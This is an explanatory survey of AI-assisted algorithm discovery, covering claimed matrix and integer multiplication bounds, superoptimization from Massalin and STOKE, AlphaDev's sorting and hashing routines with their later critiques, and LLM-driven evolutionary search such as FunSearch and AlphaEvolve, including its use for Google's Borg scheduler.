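On 24 November, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field, so the packings that Pass had hoped for do not exist. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page proof as an argument by contradiction. The proof considers networks of small tensors that test whether all the words in a list are different. A faster matrix multiplication method could compress these networks repeatedly until they fell below a separately proved minimum, so no such method can exist.

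The value 9/4 comes from a geometric picture that assigns each tensor a weight. An index shared between two places has a weight equal to the distance between them. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, one for each pair of places. In the critical arrangement, the places are at the tips of a tripod with arms of length 1, so any two are 2 apart and the three indices have a total weight of 6. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) explains that one bit shared among all three tips has a weight of 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

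The Lean check establishes that the exponent is 9/4 over every field for fixed sequences of additions, subtractions and multiplications. It leaves out division, which the manuscript's main theorem allows. This matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change it over infinite fields. The check also doesn't cover the manuscript's bound for each individual size, which is that multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

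OpenAI seems to have overlooked one of the proof's most important steps. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed that the part about lists contains a lower bound for Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates that model computer hardware. The number of gates needed to test whether n items are all different grows faster than linearly in n. Earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind were only linear.

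### Integers below n log n

Schoolbook multiplication of two n-bit integers takes about n² steps. In 1971, Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that n log n was possible, and Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Their later paper, *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition* (2025), showed that any faster algorithm, on the standard theoretical machine used in the paper, would also transpose matrices faster than expected. This is a reason to think that n log n is also the limit.

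In September 2026, OpenAI released an integer multiplication algorithm with complexity below n log n. Vitalik Buterin explains the method in *What AI math is like* (2026). Fast multiplication treats the digits of each number as a list and applies a Fourier transform, which reduces multiplying the two lists to multiplying pairs of single values. The transform consists mostly of "butterflies", small steps that replace two values with two weighted sums of them. OpenAI's algorithm uses a list length that is a product of different primes, so it can arrange the values in a grid with one axis per prime and transform along each axis.

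The usual approach would handle the axes one after another, while the new algorithm lines up their butterflies so that many happen in parallel. Simultaneous butterflies along k axes amount to a single operation on the 2^k corners of a k-dimensional cube, an operation Buterin calls a Walsh transform. Given a very large batch of these cubes, the algorithm can add and subtract partly transformed cubes so that the whole batch takes slightly less computation than transforming each cube separately.

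The new bound, n(log n)^(1−κ), is a very small improvement over n log n. Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı (2026) use a κ of about 0.0000413 in *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors*. They used a computer search to remove 185 of roughly 85,000 components from the construction, which raised κ by less than 0.2%. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound falls to half of n log n only when n, the number of bits in each input, is itself a number about 10^7,287 bits long.

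### Satisfiability and lattices

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis holds that the time needed for the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Zhou treats it as refuted, citing manuscripts from OpenAI and Anthropic among others. A refutation undermines the many proofs that a problem is hard that assume the hypothesis is true. 3-SAT can still take too long to solve in practice, even if the time grows more slowly than any exponential.

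Zhou's analysis also shows that tensor rank and the total number of circuit operations grow at the same rate for three-dimensional tensors, like those of matrix multiplication. With more dimensions, rank can be a poor measure of the operations needed, because a circuit can save far more of them by reusing intermediate results. One family of tensors, used for finding groups of k mutually connected points in a network, has rank q^k, but for large k its asymptotic circuit size is below q^(3k/4).

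In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some encryption schemes rely on particular points in one being hard to find, even for a quantum computer. The algorithm solves certain such problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the input size but much more slowly than an exponential. It matters for security even if nobody runs it, because designers choose encryption schemes and key sizes according to the best attack they know. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), concluded that the algorithm does not break the current US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the group expects the attack to improve.

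### Theory and working software

The running-time bounds of many graph and linear algebra algorithms depend on ω and now have definite values. The corresponding results for rectangular matrices are equally exact. Amanov and colleagues showed that multiplying an n by √n matrix by a √n by n matrix takes barely more than n² operations, about as many as writing down the answer. The exact formula that followed shows that this is impossible when the shared dimension grows as a higher power of n than √n. Zhou also uses the geometry of tensor prices to separate VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP.

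None of this gives programmers a faster routine for multiplying matrices or integers. The lower bound also doesn't rule out better practical schemes. Under that bound, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes at least 67 million multiplications or divisions. Full recursion with the 48-product scheme uses 12.2 billion multiplications, about 180 times as many.

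## Shorter machine code for sorting and hashing

Another way to make software faster is to remove or replace individual machine instructions in programs already in use. Each instruction does one small thing, such as copying a number or comparing two, usually in registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. A compiler improves code by applying rules its programmers wrote, so it can miss a better sequence that no rule leads to. Superoptimization instead searches possible instruction sequences for the shortest or fastest one that computes a given function.

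### Trying every program

In 1987, Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one behaves like the original. One of its finds computes the sign of a number x, which is 1, 0 or −1. A C compiler needed nine instructions for this and clever programmers needed six. The search found four, with no conditional jumps. They use the carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last sum or difference overflowed:

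1. Add x to itself. The carry is now 1 if x was negative.
2. Subtract a second register, d, and the carry from d. This leaves −1 in d if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the doubled x and the carry from zero. The carry is now 1 unless x was 0.
4. Add d and the carry to d. The result is −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x.

At first, Massalin proved that two programs were equivalent by writing both as logical formulas and comparing them. This method could check only 40 candidates per second, which limited the search to programs of up to three instructions. Running each candidate on test inputs before attempting a proof raised the rate to 50,000 per second, because most wrong programs fail on the first or second input. For the sign function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every integer from −1024 to 1024. Massalin then dropped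 the proof, checked by hand the programs that passed the tests, and found none that were incorrect.

The search also skipped any sequence containing a fragment that a shorter one could replace, but it still took several hours to reach 12 instructions. With four kinds of instruction and four registers, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible instructions, so each added instruction multiplies the number of programs by 64. There are about 7 × 10¹⁹ programs of 11 instructions. Short sequences were still useful to compilers, and *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (Granlund and Kenner, 1992) used such a search to replace conditional jumps.

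### Random edits with a mixed cost

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up the guarantee of finding the shortest program so that their search could find longer ones. Their system, STOKE, scores each candidate program by adding a measure of its errors to an estimate of its running time, so lower scores are better. It edits the program at random by changing an operation or one of its inputs, swapping two instructions, or replacing or deleting one. STOKE keeps every edit that lowers the score, and keeps an edit that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a constant. The researchers set β to 0.1, so an edit that adds 10 to the score has a 37% chance of being kept. Keeping some bad edits helps the search move on from programs that no single edit can improve.

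The error term counts the wrong bits in a candidate's output on 32 test inputs, so a partly correct program gets partial credit. STOKE also gives most of the credit for a correct value in the wrong register. Without that allowance, the search did only slightly better than random sampling on the researchers' main example.

Passing 32 tests doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. STOKE can run nearly 500,000 tests per second but fewer than 100 proofs, so it attempts a proof only when a candidate passes every test. It translates both programs into formulas and uses a theorem prover to look for a starting state that gives them different results. If no such state exists, the programs are equivalent. If the prover finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests.

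The main example was a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimized code and found an 11-instruction version that ran 1.6 times as fast as the fully optimized output of the GCC compiler. It was also slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code. GCC had split one large multiplication into four, while STOKE used a single instruction for the whole multiplication. No series of small improvements connects the two versions, so STOKE begins some searches with random instructions and optimizes for speed only after finding a correct program.

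Partial credit for correct bits can also mislead the search. If a program is meant to round its input up to a power of two, the correct answer has a single 1 bit, so a candidate that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. Later work, such as *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016), kept STOKE's cost function and trained a model to choose which edits to propose.

### AlphaDev's game

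Sorting software usually splits a long list until the pieces have only a few elements, then calls a short routine to sort each piece. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) searched for better versions of these routines with AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that, like AlphaTensor, extends AlphaZero.

AlphaDev starts with an empty program, and each move in the game appends one instruction. The state of the game is the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running it on a set of test inputs. AlphaDev's reward depends on correct outputs and speed. The speed component is either a penalty for each instruction or the measured running time.

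Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev uses a neural network to suggest moves for a tree search to explore. The network also separately predicts how correct the finished program will be and how long it will take to run. Because the network predicts running times, AlphaDev had to measure them for fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

Testing can show whether a sorting program works on every possible input if the program only compares and copies numbers, because then only their order affects what it does. Three numbers can be in 13 different orders, counting ties, so 13 tests are enough. Five numbers need 541 tests and eight need 545,835. For the larger sorts, Mankowitz and colleagues proved that, under a restriction on conditional moves, testing every combination of zeros and ones is enough. That reduces the tests for eight numbers to 256.

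### The instruction that three numbers don't need

A standard method for sorting three numbers uses three compare-and-swap steps, each of which puts two of the numbers in order. On an x86 processor, each step takes one copy, one comparison and two conditional moves, which copy a number only if the comparison had a certain result. With three loads from memory and three stores, the method takes 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found a version that takes 17.

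The first step orders two of the numbers. Call the smaller one B, the larger one C and the remaining number A. The second step compares A with C, stores the larger as the final maximum and leaves the smaller, min(A, C), in a register S. Another register, P, still holds A. The third step then puts min(A, C) and B in order:

| Third step before | Third step after |
|---|---|
| Copy S to P, so that P holds min(A, C) | No instruction |
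| Compare P with B | Compare P, which still holds A, with B |
| If P ≤ B, copy B to S | If P ≤ B, copy B to S |
| If P > B, copy B to P | If P > B, copy B to P |

Both versions end with the smallest number in P and the middle one in S. The old version computes the smallest as min(A, B, C) and the new one as min(A, B), which are equal because B ≤ C. The middle number is also correct. If A ≤ B, then A ≤ C, so min(A, C) is A and the copy changes nothing. If A > B, then B is the smallest and min(A, C), which is already in S, is the middle number.

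The copy is redundant only because of what the first step established, so a compiler that translates each compare-and-swap separately has no basis for removing it.

AlphaDev's program for sorting four elements has 28 instructions, the same as the best human program, and its program for five has 42 instead of 46. AlphaDev also searched for routines that sort lists of varying length. The human routine for up to four elements checks the length and calls a separate sort for each case. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three elements and then, if there is a fourth, puts it in place with a simplified routine.

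Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a version of STOKE's random search adapted to sorting. The random search failed to find the shortest programs from scratch. When given a nearly optimal program to edit, it matched AlphaDev on three, four and five elements and used less computing power. AlphaDev did better on the variable-length routines, where the random search had to use program length as a proxy for speed because timing every edit was too slow.

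### What the C++ library gained

DeepMind submitted sorting code to LLVM's C++ library in January 2022, and the library's maintainers accepted it after review. The researchers had translated the discovered machine code into C++, so each user's compiler chooses the final instructions. For five elements, they used a 43-instruction program because it translated into more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one. The submission was the first change to these routines in over a decade.

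The announced gains were up to 70% for five elements and about 1.7% for more than 250,000. The supplement from Mankowitz and colleagues shows how much the changes in running time varied:

| Processor and data type | 5 elements | 16 elements | 262,144 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | −70.9% | −9.1% | −1.0% |
| Intel Skylake, floating-point | −71.1% | +2.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8, 32-bit integers | −61.0% | −4.6% | −1.7% |
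| AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | −69.7% | −2.7% | No significant change |
| AMD Zen 2, 64-bit integers | −73.7% | −10.8% | −2.8% |

On the ARM processor, the routines for three to five elements took 51% to 61% less time. Sorting the long list took 1.7% less time, which by Amdahl's law means that such routines account for only about 3% of its sorting time. On the Intel processor, sorting long lists of floating-point numbers became slightly slower.

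The gain also depends on the surrounding algorithm. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that adding AlphaDev's routines for three to eight elements to quicksort, a common sorting method, made it about 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000 elements. The speedup shrank as the lists grew.

The hashing result has less published evidence. A hash function turns data into a number that programs use to look the data up quickly. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that AlphaDev had made hashing up to 30% faster in certain cases. The company added the new function, which handles inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, to its open-source C++ library Abseil in January 2023. The *Nature* paper gives no timings for hashing and discusses it only as a possible application. It also notes that a hash function has no single correct output to test against,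 so a search would have to count collisions, which are different inputs that produce the same number.

The paper also describes a routine that AlphaDev found for decoding integers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format. Each byte contains a bit that indicates whether another byte follows. Programs usually need one instruction to test this bit and another to clear it, but AlphaDev found a single addition instruction that does both. Its routine was about three times as fast as the human one for single values, though the correctness check used only 80 inputs.

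### Shorter programs and a faster search

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* also states, based on a brute-force search that took more than three days, that no program for sorting three elements has fewer than 17 instructions. Within two months, Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, one with 14 instructions and one with 15. The 14-instruction program uses a loop, so the processor may execute some of its instructions more than once. The 15-instruction program has no jumps, but it looks up each number's final position in a small table and uses arithmetic instructions that include the carry.

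Neri also wrote an ordinary C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. It ran between 1.06 and 1.29 times as fast, depending on the processor and compiler. Neri thought someone had very likely written it before.

*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) showed that 11 instructions is the minimum when only copies, comparisons and conditional moves are considered. AlphaDev's 17-instruction program also has 11 when its loads and stores are left out. Neri's shorter programs use other kinds of instruction.

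Their search tracks what a partial program does to every ordering of the input. It discards programs that have erased one of the input numbers from every register, and it merges programs that have the same effect. It then extends the programs that leave the fewest distinct orderings, since those have done the most sorting. On a notebook computer, the search found a program for three elements in 97 milliseconds, one for four in 2.4 seconds and one for five in 11 minutes. AlphaDev had taken 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17.5 hours on specialized hardware.

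An exhaustive two-week run showed that sorting four elements takes at least 20 instructions, or 28 with loads and stores. AlphaDev therefore could not have found a shorter four-element program than the human one with this instruction set.

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, showed that all of AlphaDev's improvements to fixed-length sorts follow one pattern, in which earlier comparisons make an instruction unnecessary. They turned the pattern into a systematic test and used it to shorten sorting programs for up to 128 elements.

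### Instruction count and speed

In AlphaDev's experiments, instruction count predicted the speed of some programs almost perfectly but was misleading for others. The correlation between instruction count and running time was at least 0.98 for programs without jumps that sort a fixed number of elements. It was about zero for routines that accept up to four elements and −0.68 for those that accept up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. On a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev's 29-instruction program ran faster than a human-written one with 13 because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

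The high correlations describe a trend across different lengths, but programs of the same length can still differ greatly in speed. Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 programs of the minimum length for sorting three elements. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their benchmark and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds, while a simple handwritten version with one more instruction took 6.6.

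The instruction that AlphaDev removed copies a value between registers, which needs very few processor resources. Modern processors can make the copy by changing their internal record of which register holds what, without using an arithmetic unit, but the instruction still takes up memory and time to decode.

Jumps can add much more time. A processor predicts which way a conditional jump will go and starts on the instructions that follow, and a wrong prediction wastes that work. In Ullrich and Hack's test, a handwritten sort with jumps took 27.7 milliseconds, about four times as long as one without jumps. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains in LLVM's library to both the lack of jumps and the missing copy, but these timings suggest that removing the jumps mattered far more. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015)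 had already reported large speed-ups from jump-free code for short lists, even though operation counts predicted no real advantage.

Running time also depends on how many instructions a processor can execute at once, as in the fifteenth-power example. STOKE estimates running time by adding up each instruction's typical delay, and its estimates were least accurate for programs that executed unusually many or unusually few instructions at once, so it times its best candidates on real hardware before choosing one.

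Ullrich and Hack also searched for programs that use instructions for the minimum and maximum of two numbers. For four elements, their best program has 15 instructions, the same as the standard one, but it took 7.0 milliseconds instead of 8.1.

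## Language models that evolve programs

STOKE edits programs at random, with no information about what the code is for, and evolutionary search over programs began in much the same way. In genetic programming, which the American computer scientist John Koza popularized around 1990, each candidate program is a tree. The tree for x × x + x has a plus sign at the root, one branch for x × x and another for x. Mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one, and crossover swaps branches between two trees that scored well. Any branch can replace any other, so every new tree is still a valid formula.

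Valid edits still rarely help. Suppose the target is x² + x + 1 and the pool contains x × x + x, whose tree has five branches, counting the whole tree as one. If a mutation replaces one branch with a single addition, subtraction or multiplication of two values, each either x or 1, there are 12 replacements for each branch and 60 edits in all. Only two of them reach the target, by turning the last x into x + 1 or 1 + x. The odds are much worse in a long program, where one improvement may need changes in several places that are useless or harmful on their own.

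Novikov and colleagues credit classical evolutionary methods, such as genetic programming, with results in scheduling, algorithm discovery and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits data.

A language model can make several coordinated changes to a program at once. In AlphaEvolve's search for matrix multiplication schemes, the model changed one function to add random noise to the optimizer's steps and another, much further down the file, to add a setting for the amount of noise. Random mutation would almost never produce both changes together.

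DeepMind's FunSearch, announced in December 2023, was the first well-known system to use a language model in this way for mathematical discovery. People wrote a program with one function left open, and the model wrote new versions of that function from prompts containing some of the better earlier ones. In an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis, FunSearch found 512 points with no three in a line, more than anyone had found before. It also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive.

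### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve extends the method from one function to whole files. Novikov and colleagues illustrate it with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The user puts comment lines around the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The user also supplies a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores.

AlphaEvolve starts each cycle by drawing programs from a database of earlier ones. One is the parent, which the model edits, and the others serve as inspiration. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and the other program classifies 79.6% correctly. The prompt contains both programs with their scores, instructions for the edit, and any background the user adds, such as equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve can randomly change the prompt's wording to get more varied replies.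 The model can also suggest instructions for future prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database.

The model replies with edits, each pairing an exact piece of the current code with its replacement. In this example, it increases the network's main blocks from three to six and switches to an optimizer that discourages large weights. AlphaEvolve makes the substitutions and sends the new program to the evaluator. In 2025, it used two models for this step. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

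Evaluation happens in stages because a full test can take around 100 hours of computing. A small test removes broken programs, and only programs that do well go on to harder tests. A separate call to a language model can grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity.

The program then enters the database with its scores. To keep the programs varied, AlphaEvolve draws on two older ideas. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by their features and keeps the best in each cell, so an unusual program competes only with similar ones. Island models split the programs into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on additional measures often improved results on the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that excel at different things are built differently.

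For many mathematical problems, the evolving program is a search algorithm that has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Programs that make large gains from a random start do well early in the evolutionary run, and programs that fine-tune a nearly optimal construction replace them later.

### Thousands of candidates instead of millions

Novikov and colleagues compare the system with its predecessor:

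| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate one | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | The strongest available, with better results from better models |
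| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, called the drop from millions of candidates in FunSearch to thousands in AlphaEvolve remarkable and wanted a deeper explanation of it. Fewer candidates do not necessarily mean less computing. At the upper limits, a million FunSearch candidates at 20 minutes each would take about 333,000 processor-hours, roughly the same as 3,300 AlphaEvolve candidates at 100 hours each. Davis also doubted the claim about programming languages, having found no experiments outside Python, but the AlphaEvolve paper describes an edit to a chip circuit written in Verilog, a hardware language.

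To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve matter, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time in the search for matrix multiplication schemes. They tried five reduced versions:

- Without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time.
- Without context, the prompt contained no added background on the problem.
- Without prompt evolution, the model could not suggest instructions.
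- Without whole-file evolution, only the function that measures a scheme's error could change.
- With a small model only, no stronger model contributed.

Novikov and colleagues repeated the first two tests on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve had raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Removing any of the tested components made the results worse, and they call each component's contribution significant. They plot the results as curves averaged over three runs but don't give a figure for how much each component contributed.

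### Open versions and small budgets

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but the programmer Asankhaya Sharma published an open imitation, OpenEvolve, within three weeks of the announcement. The company Sakana AI followed with ShinkaEvolve, which rejects candidates too similar to earlier ones and learns which language model to call. Smith (2026) reports in *The Little Scientist* that another open system, CodeEvolve, equals or beats AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems.

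These systems cost little to run. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that OpenEvolve cost $13 to $23 to evaluate 800 programs on a mathematical problem. Their version requests up to seven different programs in one call, so the shared part of the prompt is paid for only once. Across 16 combinations of task and model, it cut the cost of evaluating the same number of programs by an average of 71% and reached a better score in 13 of the combinations. When it requested seven programs at a time on a circle-packing problem, the first program improved on its parent in 9% of calls, while at least one of the seven did in 33%.

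Several groups have used such systems to set mathematical records. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) reports nine improved lower bounds on Ramsey numbers, found with AlphaEvolve. The Ramsey number R(4, 20), for example, is the smallest number of points at which every network must contain either four points that are all connected to each other or 20 points with no connections among them. A network with neither proves a lower bound, and AlphaEvolve raised the bound for R(4, 20) from 234 to 237. Each evolved search program seemed to work only for its own pair of numbers, even when run for a long time. These programs are therefore closer to single solutions than to algorithms that give good answers for new inputs.

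Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, adapted the same approach to OpenEvolve, at a cost of $15 to $30 per case. They looked for the largest number of ones that a table of zeros and ones can hold without having ones at all nine crossings of any three rows and three columns. They settled three open cases and gave lower bounds for 41 more. The search reached the optimum in only four of seven cases with known answers, so better tables probably exist for some of the 41.

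*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes an even smaller system, with about 400 lines of code, that keeps a single best program instead of a pool. For $27.72 and a night on a home computer, Sander improved ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. But the starting program, a standard optimizer run from many random positions, had already beaten all ten before the first paid call to the language model. The search then raised the total of the radii over 12 cases from 59.39 to 59.98. At least three quarters of the gain over the old records came from the starting program, and nearly all the rest came in the first five rounds of the search, which cost $5.

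Other systems change the language model as well as the programs. Bhan and colleagues contrast AlphaEvolve, whose model stays fixed, with TTT-Discover, which adjusts the model's weights to the problem at hand. Successful attempts can then influence later proposals without appearing in the prompt. This approach needs a model whose weights the researchers can change. Novikov and colleagues describe an earlier combination of evolution and reinforcement learning but think its benefits at AlphaEvolve's scale need more study.

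### Repeated sampling at the same cost

Evolution is most useful when a good program requires several improvements that the model rarely produces together. Suppose a program needs three improvements, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any attempt. Independent attempts produce all three together about once in a million. A search that keeps each improvement and builds on it needs about 300 attempts, even if the improvements have to come in a fixed order. But if the model writes all three together in one reply out of 20, about 20 independent attempts are enough, and a database of parent programs adds little.

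*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods. The first requests many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained minimal expert knowledge. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

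Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sampling in rounds beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may be less efficient because it makes small edits instead of writing whole programs, or because its sequential search follows poor paths for too long.

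These results are a serious challenge to elaborate evolutionary systems, though the mathematical comparison has limits. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem and could not rerun AlphaEvolve, and many of the differences are small. On the kissing number problem, the three methods found arrangements of 402 to 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593, which probably took a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. The researchers expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets. They cite a later study in which a very simple system, costing hundreds of dollars per experiment, competed with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs.

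Smith reached a similar result with a different kind of agent. Before each change, the agent had to write down a hypothesis and predict the score, and it then compared the prediction with the result. It wrote a program that finds short DNA patterns to which proteins bind. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.842 on average, against 0.803 for the widely used tool STREME. It was also 11 times as fast.

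Smith then registered a plan to remove parts of the agent and test what remained on a separate benchmark. The best of 15 independent programs from the same model was expected to score about 0.846. After 15 rounds, the full agent averaged 0.794 and used more than seven times as much text. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent sampling. The best version scored 0.890 without hypotheses or predictions. Its prompt contained little more than the problem, the scoring interface and the last attempt. This advantage disappeared on held-out data, where the best program from any of the loops scored 0.877 and the best independent one scored 0.876. The comparison covered only the DNA task and one language model.

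There is also evidence that evolution helps. AlphaEvolve did worse without it in Novikov and colleagues' own test, but the version without evolution gave the model the same simple starting program each time, which may make good programs harder to get than asking for a complete solution. The changes they show to the matrix multiplication search took 15 edits, and a model is unlikely to write all of those at once. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals, with the same model, task prompt and evaluator. Evolution kept improving with more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few.

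That experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, whereas Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger model may be able to write in one reply what a weaker one has to build up in steps.

The evolutionary runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded are consistent with both sides of the argument. Each run had 100 rounds, but the chain of edits from the starting program to the best one was typically only six edits long on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same chain. Most of the work therefore did not contribute to the final program. But when the researchers resubmitted the prompts behind 36 record-setting steps, ten times each, the new programs typically reached only 76% of the original score. Some of the best steps evidently depended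 on luck, and an evolutionary search can keep such steps and build on them.

### How much people set up

In June 2025, Davis asked DeepMind to publish the human time, computing and number of attempts with different settings that each AlphaEvolve result took, including failures. Novikov and colleagues had tried more than 50 mathematical problems but published the statements of only those where they beat the record. Davis pointed out that AlphaEvolve's many optional settings could take a lot of experience to get right, so its performance "out of the box" was unclear.

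Later work gives a partial answer. Nagda and colleagues say they put their effort into the overall scoring procedure, which gives extra credit for matching or beating the record and a bonus for a second, larger network that breaks few of the rules. Bhan and colleagues reused this procedure, but they also described the problem with tables, because language models handle networks poorly, and discouraged programs that relied on pure random search. Smith's agent went 49 runs without improvement until Smith replaced an unrealistic benchmark and restored feedback that the software had been deleting.

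Hints in the prompt can matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result and suggestions for where to put large and small circles. Gideoni and colleagues reached the system's published result in all three runs with that prompt, and in one of three with minimal hints.

How people formulate a problem can matter even more. On one of the nine mathematical problems, a bound from Fourier analysis where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the comparison had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so the search covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

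## Gains reported in data centres, chips and storage

A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while much of its processor capacity is still free. Engineers call this leftover capacity "stranded" because no further job can use it. Google's scheduler, Borg, chooses a machine for each incoming job, and better choices leave less capacity stranded. The task resembles packing items into boxes without knowing which items will arrive next, where each item has two sizes, its processor and memory requirements.

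The rule that AlphaEvolve found for Borg depends on two numbers. The share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take is c, and the share of its free memory is m:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
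|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| 8 cores, 160 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 | 4 cores, 144 GB |
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 cores, 144 GB |

The second machine scores worst because the job would leave it with 36 GB for every free core. A few ordinary jobs would then use up the cores and strand most of the memory. The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when the two shares are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines whose free resources match the proportions of the job. Among equally well-matched machines, the terms c and m favour the emptiest. A better match can make up for having less free space. A machine where the job would take 10% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory scores −2.8, the same as one where it would take 40% of both.

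Choosing the emptiest machine is the opposite of "best fit", a common packing rule that puts each item in the fullest box with room for it. Choosing the emptiest may suit Google's mix of jobs in particular, since Novikov and colleagues describe this approach as tailored to the company's workloads and capacity.

The researchers started the search from the rule that Borg was already using. A simulator scored the candidates on historical snapshots of Google's workloads and machines. The researchers then tested the winner on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google deployed it across its fleet. The risk was low because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources.

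The 0.7% figure is the best supported of Google's own deployment figures because it was measured live, but outsiders can't reproduce it without the old rule, the workloads and the fleet data. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) only repeats Google's figure. The new rule is public, so other operators could at least try it on their own workloads.

### Kernels and circuits

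AlphaEvolve evaluated candidate tile-size heuristics for training Gemini by timing each one on real TPUs. Novikov and colleagues say the search took days, compared with months of engineering for a handwritten heuristic.

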